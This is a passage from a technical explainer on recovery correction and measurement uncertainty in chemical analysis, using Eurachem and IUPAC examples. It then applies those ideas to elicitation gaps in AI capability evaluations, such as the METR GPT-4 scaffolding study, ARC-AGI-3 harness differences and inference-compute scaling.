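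Thompson and colleagues suggest that a laboratory probably needs at least ten diverse matrices, and that the standard deviation of recovery across them should be the main part of the recovery's uncertainty. If the method is for a narrow category such as bovine liver, the specimens should differ in the animal's sex, age and breed and in how long the liver was stored. Ten portions of the same liver would show only the scatter of the procedure.

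The table treats the 5% as known, but a laboratory that has tested only a few matrices can estimate it only roughly. If ten recoveries have a standard deviation of 5%, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 3.4% to 9.1%. If three recoveries have the same standard deviation, the interval runs from 2.6% to 31%.

### Testing whether recoveries differ

Recoveries from different materials always vary somewhat, because each has its own measurement error. Eurachem tests whether two of them differ by more than this error would explain. The recoveries Rᵢ and Rⱼ count as equivalent (equation 15) if

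|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| ≤ k √( u²(Rᵢ) + u²(Rⱼ) )

With k = 2, the test shows a difference about 5% of the time when there is none. Comparing three recoveries in pairs raises the chance of at least one false positive to as much as 14%. With 22 recoveries there are 231 pairs, and about a dozen would show a difference by chance.

For larger sets, Eurachem therefore uses a single chi-squared test. The laboratory calculates a weighted mean, in which precise recoveries count for more (equation 16.1), and then adds up the squared deviations from it, each relative to its own uncertainty (equation 16.2):

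R̿ = Σ( Rₖ/u²(Rₖ) ) / Σ( 1/u²(Rₖ) )

χ² = Σ ( (Rₖ − R̿)/u(Rₖ) )²

If measurement error alone causes the differences, χ² should be close to N − 1. A value above the 95% limit of the chi-squared distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom shows that the recoveries differ by more than measurement error would explain.

Suppose a laboratory finds recoveries of 0.90 for apples, 0.88 for pears and 0.70 for spinach, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.02. The weighted mean is 0.827 and χ² is 61, far above the limit of 5.99 for three recoveries. The pairwise test traces the disagreement to spinach, which differs from apples by about 7 times the uncertainty of their difference. Apples and pears differ by only 0.7 times the uncertainty of theirs.

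The laboratory can then use separate recoveries, about 0.89 for the two fruits and 0.70 for spinach. A spinach sample containing 0.100 mg/kg gives a reading of 0.070 mg/kg, and dividing the reading by 0.70 yields 0.100 ± 0.006 mg/kg.

If a laboratory cannot sort its samples into groups, for example because of operational constraints, Eurachem suggests keeping the common mean and adding the relative standard deviation of the recoveries as another uncertainty component. Here that standard deviation is 13%, and the spinach result becomes 0.085 ± 0.023 mg/kg with k = 2. The value is less accurate and the interval much wider, but the interval includes the true concentration. Without the extra component, the interval would be only ±0.002 mg/kg and would exclude the true concentration. Eurachem acknowledges that the extra component counts some measurement error twice, since that error is also part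 of the observed differences.

If the resulting uncertainty is too large, a laboratory can make the method less sensitive to the matrix. Eurachem mentions doing this by cleaning up the extract better or by using standard addition.

### Arsenic in sediments

Eurachem's examples B4 to B6 show how much the choice of references matters for a method that measures total arsenic in sediments. Portuguese law classifies sediments by arsenic content, with a class boundary at 20 mg/kg, and the class affects what may be done with dredged material. Eurachem uses the width of the classes to derive a maximum expanded uncertainty of 3.75 mg/kg near this boundary.

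Example B4 uses one CRM, a sediment from Lake Ontario with a certified value of 23.00 ± 1.84 mg/kg. Ten analyses on ten days have a mean of 21.04 mg/kg, so the recovery is 0.915, with a standard uncertainty of 0.038. The recovery differs from 1 by 2.24 times its standard uncertainty, just under Eurachem's limit of 2.26 for ten results, so the results stay uncorrected. With the usual factor of 2, the recovery would have failed. The laboratory's own samples are marine sediments, and Eurachem assumes that the method performs equally well on them and on the lake sediment.

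Example B5 adds two of those marine sediments, which the laboratory spiked with arsenic. Their recoveries are 0.901 and 1.034, and the mean of all three is 0.950. Eurachem includes the standard deviation of the three recoveries, 0.073, which raises the standard uncertainty of the mean recovery to 0.080. Three recoveries give two degrees of freedom, so the coverage factor rises from 2 to 4.30. The expanded uncertainty of a single result is then 39.5%, which is acceptable only below 9.5 mg/kg. Most of the increase comes from the coverage factor, since with k = 2 the expanded uncertainty would have been about 18%.

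The pairwise tests give ratios of 0.3, 1.3 and 1.5, all below 2. Eurachem therefore treats the recoveries as equivalent and drops the extra component, which reduces the expanded uncertainty to 11.1%. However, the tests were not very sensitive. The recovery of 1.034 has a standard uncertainty of 0.082, so it would have failed only if it differed from the CRM's recovery by at least 0.18.

The unweighted mean of 0.950 also gives this imprecise recovery the same weight as the others. Weighting by precision, as in equation 16.1, gives a mean of 0.918 with a standard uncertainty of 0.024. This mean differs from 1 by 3.4 times its uncertainty, so with this weighting the same three materials would have led to a correction.

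Example B6 replaces these references with 22 samples from proficiency tests between 2014 and 2019, each analysed once. The recoveries range from 0.83 to 1.02, with a mean of 0.917, and 21 of the 22 are below 1. The chi-squared value is 8.80, well below the limit of 32.7, so Eurachem again leaves out the spread between sediments. The mean recovery then has a standard uncertainty of 0.016 and differs from 1 by 5.2 times that amount. Eurachem corrects the results only in this example.

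The table compares the examples for a sediment that gives a reading of 19 mg/kg.

| Example | Mean recovery and its standard uncertainty | Expanded uncertainty of a single result | Reported result (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B4, one CRM | 0.915 (0.038) | 11.8% | 19.0 ± 2.2 |
| B5, CRM and two spikes, with spread | 0.950 (0.080) | 39.5% | 19.0 ± 7.5 |
| B5, without spread | 0.950 (0.032) | 11.1% | 19.0 ± 2.1 |
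| B6, 22 proficiency-test samples | 0.917 (0.016) | 16.0% | 20.7 ± 3.3 |

The correction in B6 moves the reported value across the legal boundary of 20 mg/kg, so a regulator who looked only at that value would classify the sediment differently. All the intervals include 20, however, so the class is uncertain with or without the correction. The evidence for a loss of about 8% is good. The CRM, the weighted mean in B5 and the proficiency tests all indicate it, and the difference from 1 is significant for the last two.

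B6 has the best-known recovery but a larger total uncertainty than B4, because its estimated random scatter is 7.8%, compared with 4.5% in B4. Eurachem got the 4.5% by excluding one series of ten analyses with a standard deviation of 12.4%, although it recognised that uneven sediment could be the cause. Including that series would raise the scatter in B4 to about 7.4% and the expanded uncertainty to nearly 17%.

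The chi-squared value in B6, 8.80, is also surprisingly low. For 22 recoveries it should be around 21, and a value this low would occur by chance only about once in a hundred. The laboratory probably overestimated the scatter for these samples, since it estimated it from repeated analyses of an arsenic solution. With the 4.5% scatter from B4, χ² would be about 20, so the recoveries would still be judged equivalent.

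Eurachem also allows the laboratory in B6 to keep the spread of 0.046 in the uncertainty of the recovery. The mean recovery then differs from 1 by only 1.7 times its uncertainty, so the results need no correction. This confuses the two quantities from the fruit example. The spread shows how far the recovery from one sediment may be from the average, but the laboratory needs the uncertainty of the mean to judge whether the average is below 1. To allow for differences between sediments, the laboratory can correct for the mean recovery and include the spread in the uncertainty of the corrected result.

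Eurachem considers all three evaluations technically correct, but each applies only to certain samples. B4 covers sediments whose matrix affects the measurement as it does in the Lake Ontario material, and B5 extends this to sediments like the two spiked ones. B6 is most likely to suit an unfamiliar sediment, because it draws on the greatest variety.

### Checking that an old estimate still applies

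Most laboratories measure recoveries thoroughly when they validate a method, then use the resulting estimates for months or years. During that time the solvent supplier, the instrument or the analyst may change. Thompson and colleagues therefore say that every routine run must include a reference material or spiked samples as a control.

The laboratory plots the control's recovery for each run on a control chart, with limits based on the variation between runs during validation. If the validation gave a mean recovery of 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs, limits at three standard deviations would be 0.81 and 0.99. While the control stays within these limits, the laboratory keeps using 0.90. If a run gives 0.78, the laboratory has to investigate and may have to reject the run or measure the recovery again.

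For the control, the laboratory can use one stable material in every run or spike a random selection of the clients' samples. Thompson and colleagues consider spiking the clients' samples more representative but more work.

For runs that are in control, Thompson and colleagues prefer the validation estimate of recovery to each run's own control recovery because it is less uncertain. In this example, the mean of 20 validation runs has a standard uncertainty of 0.007, compared with 0.03 for a single recovery. They use the control chart only to check that nothing has changed. Daily correction makes more sense if the recovery really does shift from day to day and the control shifts with the samples.

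A control chart detects sudden large changes well but is slow to detect small ones. If the mean recovery in the example fell from 0.90 to 0.87, only about one run in 44 would be below the lower limit. A laboratory can notice such a shift sooner by looking for long series of results on the same side of the mean.

The chart also shows only how the method performs on the control material. If a laboratory that validated its method on apples and pears starts to receive spinach, the results for an apple control will stay within their limits even if the solvent extracts pesticide poorly from spinach leaves. For a new matrix, Thompson and colleagues recommend measuring the recovery and its uncertainty in a separate experiment.

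## How do the guides turn an uncorrected bias into an uncertainty?

A laboratory that has measured a bias does not always correct for it. The law may require uncorrected results, or the laboratory may doubt that its reference materials resemble its clients' samples. According to *Treatment of uncorrected bias*, part of a statistics handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), correction in a factory can cost more than it is worth if someone has to rewrite software or adjust figures by hand. A laboratory that does not correct reports the value it measured and enlarges the uncertainty to allow for the bias. The guides differ on how much to enlarge it, and Eurachem still agrees with Eurolab's earlier warning that no generally accepted procedure has emerged.

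### IUPAC's four cases

Thompson and colleagues distinguish four cases, which depend on the measured recovery and what the laboratory does with it.

| Case | Treatment of the result | Treatment of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| (a) R does not differ significantly from 1 | No correction | Include u(R) |
| (b) R differs significantly from 1, and the laboratory corrects | Divide by R | Include u(R)/R |
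| (c) R differs significantly from 1, but the laboratory does not correct | No correction | Enlarge substantially |
| (d) The method is empirical | No correction | Set u(R) to 0 |

In case (a), the laboratory must not count u(R) twice, since its precision data may already include some of the variation in recovery.

In case (b), correction adds the uncertainty of the recovery to that of the reading, but Thompson and colleagues reject the idea that this makes the result worse. The smaller uncertainty of an uncorrected result is right only for an empirical method, where the reading defines the quantity. If the client wants the total concentration, the uncertainty of the uncorrected result must also cover the part that was not recovered, which makes it at least comparable with that of the corrected result.

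### A small bias

The guides can give different uncertainties for the same data. In Koch's example with one CRM, the laboratory read 3.48% high, but this bias was not significant. A laboratory following IUPAC or Eurachem would therefore take the recovery as 1 and include only the recovery's standard uncertainty, 2.4%. Following Nordtest, it would use a u(bias) of 4.2%.

The 2.4% is the uncertainty in the laboratory's estimate of its recovery. The 4.2% is how far an uncorrected result typically is from the true value if the measured bias is real, so it includes both the 3.48% and the uncertainty in estimating it.

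To get the uncertainty of a client's result, the laboratory adds its long-term scatter. The University of Tartu gives the main Nordtest equation as

u_c = √( u(Rw)² + u(bias)² )

where u(Rw) is the within-laboratory reproducibility, Nordtest's name for intermediate precision. If u(Rw) is 2.2% and a sample reads 10.0, the results with k = 2 are as follows.

| Treatment | Result | Interval |
|---|---|---|
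| Take the recovery as 1 (IUPAC, Eurachem) | 10.0 ± 0.65 | 9.35 to 10.65 |
| Add the bias to the uncertainty (Nordtest) | 10.0 ± 0.94 | 9.06 to 10.94 |
| Correct despite the test | 9.66 ± 0.62 | 9.05 to 10.28 |

Taking the recovery as 1 excludes values between 9.05 and 9.35, which are plausible if the bias is real. Nordtest's interval includes nearly all of them, but it also extends well above the corrected interval.

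Eurachem's leaflet *Treatment of an observed bias* (2017) advises correcting for a bias only if the uncertainty of the correction is smaller than the uncertainty component that would arise from leaving the bias in. Subtracting the variance due to chance from the square of the measured bias gives an estimate of the real bias here of √(3.48² − 2.3²), or about 2.6%. The choice is close, because correction would replace an error of roughly that size with an uncertainty of 2.3%.

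### A large loss

The choice matters much more when the loss is large. Suppose a laboratory's recovery of a pesticide from apples is 0.70 with a standard uncertainty of 0.05, and it measures 0.070 mg/kg in a client's apples. The recovery differs from 1 by six times its standard uncertainty. The calculations below give the expanded uncertainty in mg/kg with k = 2. They leave out the scatter of the reading so that they differ only in how they treat the recovery.

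Correction gives 0.070/0.70 = 0.100 mg/kg. The relative standard uncertainty is 0.05/0.70 = 7.1%, so the result is 0.100 ± 0.014 mg/kg.

For a laboratory that doesn't correct, Thompson and colleagues describe a simple approach that adds the missing correction to the expanded uncertainty:

U = U_c + (c/R − c)

Here c is the reading and U_c is the expanded uncertainty calculated as if there were no bias. With R taken as 1, U_c is 2 × 0.05 × 0.070 = 0.007 mg/kg. The missing correction is 0.030 mg/kg, so U is 0.007 + 0.030 = 0.037 mg/kg. Thompson and colleagues note that this departs from the principle of treating every uncertainty as a standard deviation.

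They also offer an alternative for when the analyst judges that the difference doesn't matter in normal use. In that case the significance test should have used a larger u(R), and the laboratory can calculate how large it would have to be for the recovery to just pass:

u(R) = |1 − R|/t

With t = 2 this is 0.15. Dividing by R, as in case (b), gives 21%, which agrees with Thompson and colleagues' remark that a recovery of about 70% adds close to 20% before the coverage factor is applied. The expanded uncertainty is 0.030 mg/kg, equal to the missing correction. Whenever k equals t, the interval ends at the corrected value, so it does not allow for a recovery below the estimate. If the recovery were really 0.65, the apples would contain 0.108 mg/kg, which is outside the interval. A 30% loss is also hard to dismiss as unimportant, so this approach suits smaller biases better.

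Nordtest's term combines the bias of 30% with the 7.1% from the recovery experiment:

u(bias) = √(30² + 7.1²) = 30.8%

This is 0.0216 mg/kg, or 0.043 mg/kg after expansion.

Eurachem's formula for a single reference material or spiked blank (equation 17) has the same terms under the square root, but multiplies the result by the mean recovery:

u(R̄) = R̄ × √( (R̄ − 1)² + (s(c)/(c̄√n))² + (u(C)/C)² )

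For the apples, this is 0.70 × 0.308 = 0.216. What the factor of 0.70 does to the final result depends on the next step. Eurachem calculates the combined uncertainty (equation 20) as

u_c = c × √( s′_I² + u′(R̄)² )

where s′_I is the relative intermediate precision and u′(R̄) is the relative uncertainty of the recovery. Elsewhere in the guide, u′(R̄) is u(R̄)/R̄ if the recovery differs from 1, and u(R̄)/1 if the laboratory takes the recovery as 1. An uncorrected result with a recovery of 0.70 fits both descriptions, and the guide does not state which to use. Dividing by 0.70 cancels the leading factor and gives Nordtest's 30.8%. Dividing by 1 leaves 21.6%.

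| Treatment | Reported result (mg/kg) | Interval (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Correction by 1/R | 0.100 ± 0.014 | 0.086 to 0.114 |
| IUPAC, U_c + (c/R − c) | 0.070 ± 0.037 | 0.033 to 0.107 |
| IUPAC, u(R) = \|1 − R\|/t | 0.070 ± 0.030 | 0.040 to 0.100 |
| Nordtest | 0.070 ± 0.043 | 0.027 to 0.113 |
| Eurachem equation 17, divided by R̄ | 0.070 ± 0.043 | 0.027 to 0.113 |
| Eurachem equation 17, divided by 1 | 0.070 ± 0.030 | 0.040 to 0.100 |

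Dividing by R̄ is the safer interpretation. The missing 0.030 mg/kg is 30% of the true concentration but 43% of the measured value, so the corrected value is 43% above the measured one. The uncertainty already understates this difference, and keeping the factor of 0.70 makes the uncertainty even smaller. If the recovery is kept as a factor and the other components are small, the interval reaches the corrected value only for recoveries above about 0.71. With Nordtest's term, it does so for recoveries above 0.50. At a recovery of 0.40, for example, apples containing 0.100 mg/kg would give a measured value of 0.040 mg/kg, and Nordtest's interval would end at about 0.088 mg/kg, short of the true concentration.

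### Several reference materials

With several reference materials or spiked blanks, Eurachem averages the squared deviations from full recovery and the squared relative uncertainties of the reference values (equation 18):

u(R̄) = R̄ × √( Σ(R̄ᵢ − 1)²/N + Σ(u(Cᵢ)/Cᵢ)²/N )

The guide calls the part that comes from the deviations the "mean squared error" (MSE), but defines it as

MSE = √( Σ(R̄ᵢ − 1)²/N )

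This is a root mean square, the same quantity as Nordtest's RMSbias, although it is labelled a mean squared error. Taking the label literally could cause a serious mistake. If every recovery were 0.70, the mean squared error would be 0.09 and its square root 0.30, so a laboratory that used 0.09 as the standard uncertainty would allow 9% for a loss of 30%.

Eurachem's worked example has three orthophosphate materials with recoveries close to 1 (1.031, 1.032 and 0.960). These recoveries have a root mean square deviation of 3.4%, and the reference values contribute 4.2%. Equation 18 gives 5.5%, compared with the 3.7% that Eurachem calculates for the uncertainty of the mean recovery. The equation's leading factor is 1.008, so it barely changes the result.

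Eurachem also allows the laboratory to replace the root mean square with the largest single deviation, which raises the 5.5% to 5.8%. The reference-value term is adequate only if the materials have similar relative uncertainties, but in this example the proficiency-test value is almost three times as uncertain as the CRMs. In such cases, Eurachem recommends using the largest of these uncertainties instead. With both maxima, u(R̄) is 7.7%, so options that Eurachem treats as equally acceptable can give uncertainties that differ by 40%.

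### The drawbacks of enlarging the uncertainty

Eurachem lists four disadvantages of allowing for a bias in this way:

- It is not very consistent with the GUM, which strongly recommends correcting for recognised, significant systematic effects.
- The interval is generally not centred on the best estimate. For the apples, its centre is 0.070 mg/kg when the best estimate is 0.100.
- The uncertainty can be much larger than that of a corrected result, in this case three times as large with Nordtest's term.
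- It can seriously increase the risk of wrong decisions about whether a product meets a limit, and may require a different decision rule.

An example from the European Commission's *Report on the relationship between analytical results, measurement uncertainty, recovery factors* (2004) illustrates the last of these. The legal limit for total aflatoxin, a group of mould toxins, in nuts was 4 µg/kg. Two countries analyse the same consignment with a method that recovers 70%, and both measure 3.5 µg/kg. The country that doesn't correct for recovery reports 3.5 µg/kg and may accept the nuts, while the other reports 5.0 µg/kg and may reject them.

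The report also recommends subtracting the expanded uncertainty from the result, so that authorities act only if the remainder exceeds the limit. Suppose the method's results scatter by 10% and the recovery of 0.70 has the same uncertainty as before. A corrected result then has an expanded uncertainty of 25% and must exceed 5.3 µg/kg before the authority can act, so even the corrected 5.0 would fall just short. If the laboratory leaves its results uncorrected and adds Nordtest's term, the expanded uncertainty is 65%. The reading must then exceed 11.4 µg/kg, which corresponds to a real concentration of about 16 µg/kg, four times the limit. The enlarged uncertainty therefore gives the producer much more benefit of the doubt than the evidence justifies.

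Eurachem considers enlarging the uncertainty feasible only if the total stays below the maximum that the intended use allows. For the apples, the uncertainty is already 62% of the reading before the laboratory includes any scatter, and repeating the client's analysis cannot reduce it.

### Who recommends correction

Thompson and colleagues recommend correcting quantitative results for recovery unless there is a specific reason not to, for example because the method is empirical, a contractual or legal limit is based on uncorrected data, or the recovery is known to be close to 1. The laboratory should state whether it has corrected the result and, if so, by how much and how it derived the correction.

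According to a footnote in the guidelines, IUPAC, ISO and Eurachem accept both the scientific principles and the recommendations. AOAC International, an association that validates analytical methods, accepts the principles but disagrees that laboratories should correct for recovery as a general policy.

FAO's *Harmonized IUPAC Guidelines for the Use of Recovery Information on Analytical Measurement* contains a proposal for the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, to adopt a weaker version of the recommendation. This version drops the first two sentences, which state the general rule and its exceptions, but keeps the requirement to disclose any correction. Under it, both countries in the aflatoxin example could report as they did if each made its treatment of recovery clear.

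The European Union has no single rule. In 2004 the European Commission advised its working groups to decide case by case, and to consider requiring correction for contaminants in food and undesirable substances in feed. Legislation from 2003 already required authorities to use recovery-corrected results when checking for the mould toxins aflatoxin and patulin.

For pesticide residues, the EU instead limits the bias by requiring the mean recovery from spiked samples to fall within the 70% to 120% range described earlier. A single recovery test may give anything from 60% to 140%. Eurachem explains that this approach lets laboratories choose a method that suits their resources, as long as the bias is acceptable. If a laboratory reports an uncorrected result of 0.100 mg/kg, a mean recovery within the permitted range would correspond to a true concentration between 0.083 and 0.143 mg/kg.

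One reason for the disagreement is that a laboratory may know the size of a bias but not its cause. Eurachem's 2017 leaflet does not generally recommend correction in that situation. NIST also considers correction hard to justify when nobody fully understands the mechanism or when the bias does not repeat. The concern is reasonable, since a bias with an unknown cause may disappear or change sign in the next sample. But consistently low recoveries from many materials, as in Eurachem's arsenic example, are good evidence of a general loss even if nobody can explain it, while a result from a single CRM is not.

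### Simulations of the alternatives

*Treatment of bias in estimating measurement uncertainty* (O'Donnell and Hibbert, 2005) compared the options in a simulation with 125,000 iterations, counting how often the interval formed by the result and its expanded uncertainty included the true value. Always correcting for the estimated bias did best across the whole range of biases. For laboratories that instead enlarge the uncertainty when the bias is significant, adding the absolute bias to the expanded uncertainty worked best, as in IUPAC's simple approach. When the bias is modest and estimated from few measurements, combining all the terms as a root sum of squares gives a similar interval and is easier to adapt to the small number of results. In Koch's example, simple addition gives ±10.0% and Nordtest's root sum of squares gives ±9.4%.

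The bias in this simulation was a run bias, which a laboratory estimates by analysing a CRM once in each run. *Do we really need to account for run bias*, a published comment, called the advice to correct for this bias logically inconsistent, arguing that the advice wrongly assumes measurement uncertainty is estimated under repeatability conditions. If the uncertainty is estimated from results on many days, the scatter already includes shifts between runs. In their *Reply to “Do we really need to account for run bias”* (2007), O'Donnell and Hibbert defended combining the repeatability with the uncertainty of the bias estimate, which they say gives a realistic uncertainty instead of a "safe" one.

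Such a correction removes the shift between runs but adds the random error of one CRM analysis, so whether it makes results more precise depends on the procedure. For the bauxite procedure described earlier, with an assumed scatter of 0.15 percentage points within a day and shifts of 0.247 between days, it would reduce the scatter of a single result from 0.289 to 0.212. If the within-day and between-day figures were swapped, it would increase the scatter to 0.349.

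### Size without direction

Nordtest's formula discards the sign of a bias. IUPAC's addition uses the sign to calculate the missing correction, but then applies that correction on both sides of the result. Either way, the laboratory reports a symmetric interval around a value it knows is biased. Thompson and colleagues point out that the true value is then likely to be near one end of the interval, usually the upper end.

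In the apple example, the evidence rules out practically the whole lower half of Nordtest's interval. The true concentration could be 0.070 mg/kg, the centre of the interval, only if the recovery were 1.00, which is six standard uncertainties above the estimate. It could be 0.027 mg/kg, the lower end, only if the procedure found 2.6 times as much pesticide as the apples contained. An elicitation gap in an AI evaluation also has a known direction, so a symmetric uncertainty around the score would include equally unsupported values below it.

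Losing the direction of the bias also affects calculations that use the results. An agency that averages a hundred uncorrected results might treat their uncertainties as independent and divide the 30.8% by 10. That would give an uncertainty of about 3%, although the average would still be 30% too low. To prevent this, NIST asks for a method that lets others use both the bias and the uncertainty in their own calculations.

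A laboratory that cannot correct its results can report the recovery separately, which both IUPAC and Eurachem allow. If it reports a reading of 0.070 mg/kg and a recovery of 0.70 ± 0.10 (k = 2), anyone who needs the total can divide the reading by the recovery to get 0.100 ± 0.014 mg/kg. This uncertainty does not include the scatter of the reading.

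## Can later gains from better scaffolding or prompting show how far an AI evaluation fell short?

A laboratory can check its solvent by extracting the same apples with a stronger one. AI evaluators can make a similar check when the same model later scores higher with better scaffolding, better prompts or more computation. The later score could serve as the reference value for estimating the first evaluation's bias, depending on what the evaluator meant to measure.

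### Choosing the measurand

ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI models on unfamiliar puzzles, gives one model two scores in its September 2026 report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, because the scores measure different things. One is for comparing models when they all use the same minimal software. The other measures how well a model does with the features its own provider designed for it.

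If the measurand is the score under a fixed protocol, there is no elicitation gap, and a higher score with a different harness is a result for a different measurand. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) takes this view and recommends comparing models with the same or an equivalent scaffold, because an evaluator who optimises the scaffold for each model separately is comparing whole agent systems. For a company choosing a model for a particular application, *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) recommends tuning the prompt to each model first, because companies commonly do this for the model they use and it can change which model ranks first. The two recommendations are compatible because they concern different measurands.

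If the measurand is what a capable user could obtain from the model, a fixed protocol can underestimate it, and a later score is a candidate reference value. But "a capable user" is too vague, because malicious actors differ in elicitation skill, subject expertise and available computation, as the AI Security Institute (AISI) points out. The measurand also needs a date, because techniques improve while the model stays the same. A usable definition might be the share of these tasks that a skilled programmer could get this model to solve within a year of its release, using commercially available tools and spending at most $300 per task. Each of those choices can change the correct value, just as including or excluding the peel does for the apples.

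### Conditions for a fair comparison

The later score has to come from the same model weights (the numerical values that training produces), the same tasks and the same scoring, and neither evaluator should have tuned anything on those tasks. Their computing budgets can differ, since extra computation is one form of better elicitation, but both evaluators have to state them.

It can be hard to guarantee that a later evaluation uses the same weights, because developers release several versions of a model under nearly the same name. Even identical weights can perform differently, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies. Companies that host a model may store its weights at lower precision or allow it less text at a time. A later evaluator who uses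 a better host could get a higher score without any improvement in elicitation.

One widely repeated comparison broke the first condition. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two OpenAI models were run on different harnesses. On the harness used for Sol, Astra scored 62.7%. Changing the model therefore accounts for 55 points of the 92-point difference, and only the 37 points from changing the harness can be evidence about elicitation.

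### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an early attempt to measure gains from elicitation. It tested agents, meaning models with scaffolding that lets them act, on 195 tasks from 12 families. The tasks ranged from repairing a web server to answering difficult science questions, and METR had not used any of them to develop its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task, by which point success rates had stopped rising.

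METR built four scaffolds of increasing complexity. The first let the model run commands and Python code. The second used OpenAI's format for chat and tool calls, and the third added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. In the fourth, the model generated eight possible actions at each step, and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings chose among them.

| Model | Scaffold | Success rate (95% interval) |
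|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 before OpenAI's post-training | Basic | 5 ± 2% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Basic | 30 ± 6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | All tools and reward model | 38 ± 6% |

The first two rows describe different models, as if the laboratory had analysed a second batch of apples. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into one that follows instructions, changes the weights. The increase from 5% to 30% is therefore not an elicitation gap for a fixed model. It would count towards the gap only if the measurand included what someone with the raw weights could achieve by training them further, which would be a sensible choice for published or stolen weights.

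The increase from 30% to 38% is a better candidate, because the model that proposes the actions stays the same. But the more elaborate agent also uses a reward model, which METR made by fine-tuning GPT-4, so it contains a second set of trained weights. The size of the gain is also uncertain. If the two success rates had independent errors, the difference would be 8 ± 8.5 percentage points, which is consistent with no gain and with a gain of 16 points. Comparing the agents task by task would usually be more precise, but METR still reports that the gain was not statistically significant.

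METR gives reasons why its estimates could be too high. It chose tasks that it expected to distinguish between these particular agents, and it included some task families only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one of their tasks. Both choices may exaggerate the differences between agents. METR also spent only a day or two prompting the raw model, so more work on the prompts could probably raise that model's 5% result.

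METR's measured gains could also understate the room for improvement. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and it left out obvious techniques such as training the model on human demonstrations. OpenAI might already have optimised its model for tasks like these, which could leave more room for improvement on dangerous tasks it had not optimised for. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent, but expected "substantial headroom" to remain.

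AutoGPT and an agent built with LangChain, both publicly available, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. So a later evaluator can easily get a lower score than the first one, and that lower score gives no information about the first evaluator's bias.

### One model on two harnesses

Two and a half years later, a change of harness produced a much larger difference. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, and its scores depend on how efficiently a player solves them compared with humans. On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations (compaction). ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

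| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The figures usually quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores on each harness and come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points. A larger budget doesn't explain the gap, because at maximum effort the Standard run cost about $26,000 and the run on the other harness cost about $17,000.

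OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the mechanism in July, using GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize's figures are stronger evidence because an outside organisation obtained them on unpublished tasks, whereas OpenAI tested its own model on public games.

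For a user who wants to know what Astra can do on such puzzles, 99.9% is an unusually good reference value, because a better harness could raise the score by at most 0.1 percentage points. Most later scores are further below the maximum, so a better harness could still raise them by more.

The Standard results also show that a plateau can mislead evaluators. Raising the effort from xhigh to max added only 3.4 points, so an evaluator with only this harness could easily have concluded that Astra was approaching its limit at around 65%, when the same model could reach almost 100%.

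### More computation on one harness

Another way to get a later reference is to keep the same harness and let the model work longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks this way. In the main experiment, six models used one scaffold and had between 5 and 30 million tokens for each attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance. The results for smaller budgets come from cutting off the same attempts earlier, so the weights, tasks and scoring are identical, and luck affects the comparison less than it would with separate runs.

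The size of the gain depended on the subject. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's summary of the study its researchers led, reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that more computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

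In some subjects, performance keeps improving up to the largest token budgets anyone has tested. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks became solvable only between 10 and 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of the 4.6 doublings. If the pattern continued, the model would reach about 35% with 100 million tokens and 41% with 200 million.

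| Budget used for the reference (tokens) | Reference score | Bias of the 5% result (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 30% | −25 |
| 100 million | 35% | −30 |
| 200 million | 41% | −36 |

The evaluation's bias would therefore have no definite value until the evaluator decides how much the user can spend. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so many users could afford a larger budget. AISI treats any score taken while the curve is still rising as a lower bound.

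The help a model receives during an attempt is also part of the measurand. McFadyen and colleagues ran their tasks under two conditions. In one, the model learned only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it learned whether each answer was right and could try again, up to 999 times, until it got one right. The second condition is a suitable reference when the user is a hacker, who can see whether an attack has worked, but a poor one when the user is a patient asking a medical question, who isn't told whether the answer is right.

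A gain measured on one model may not apply to another, just as a recovery measured in apples may not apply to spinach. AISI found that newer models benefit more from extra computation. When one recent model's budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task it could complete 80% of the time rose from about 40 minutes of human work to about 4 hours. An evaluator who corrected that model's result using an older model's smaller gain would still underestimate what the newer model can do.

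### Two solved problems or five

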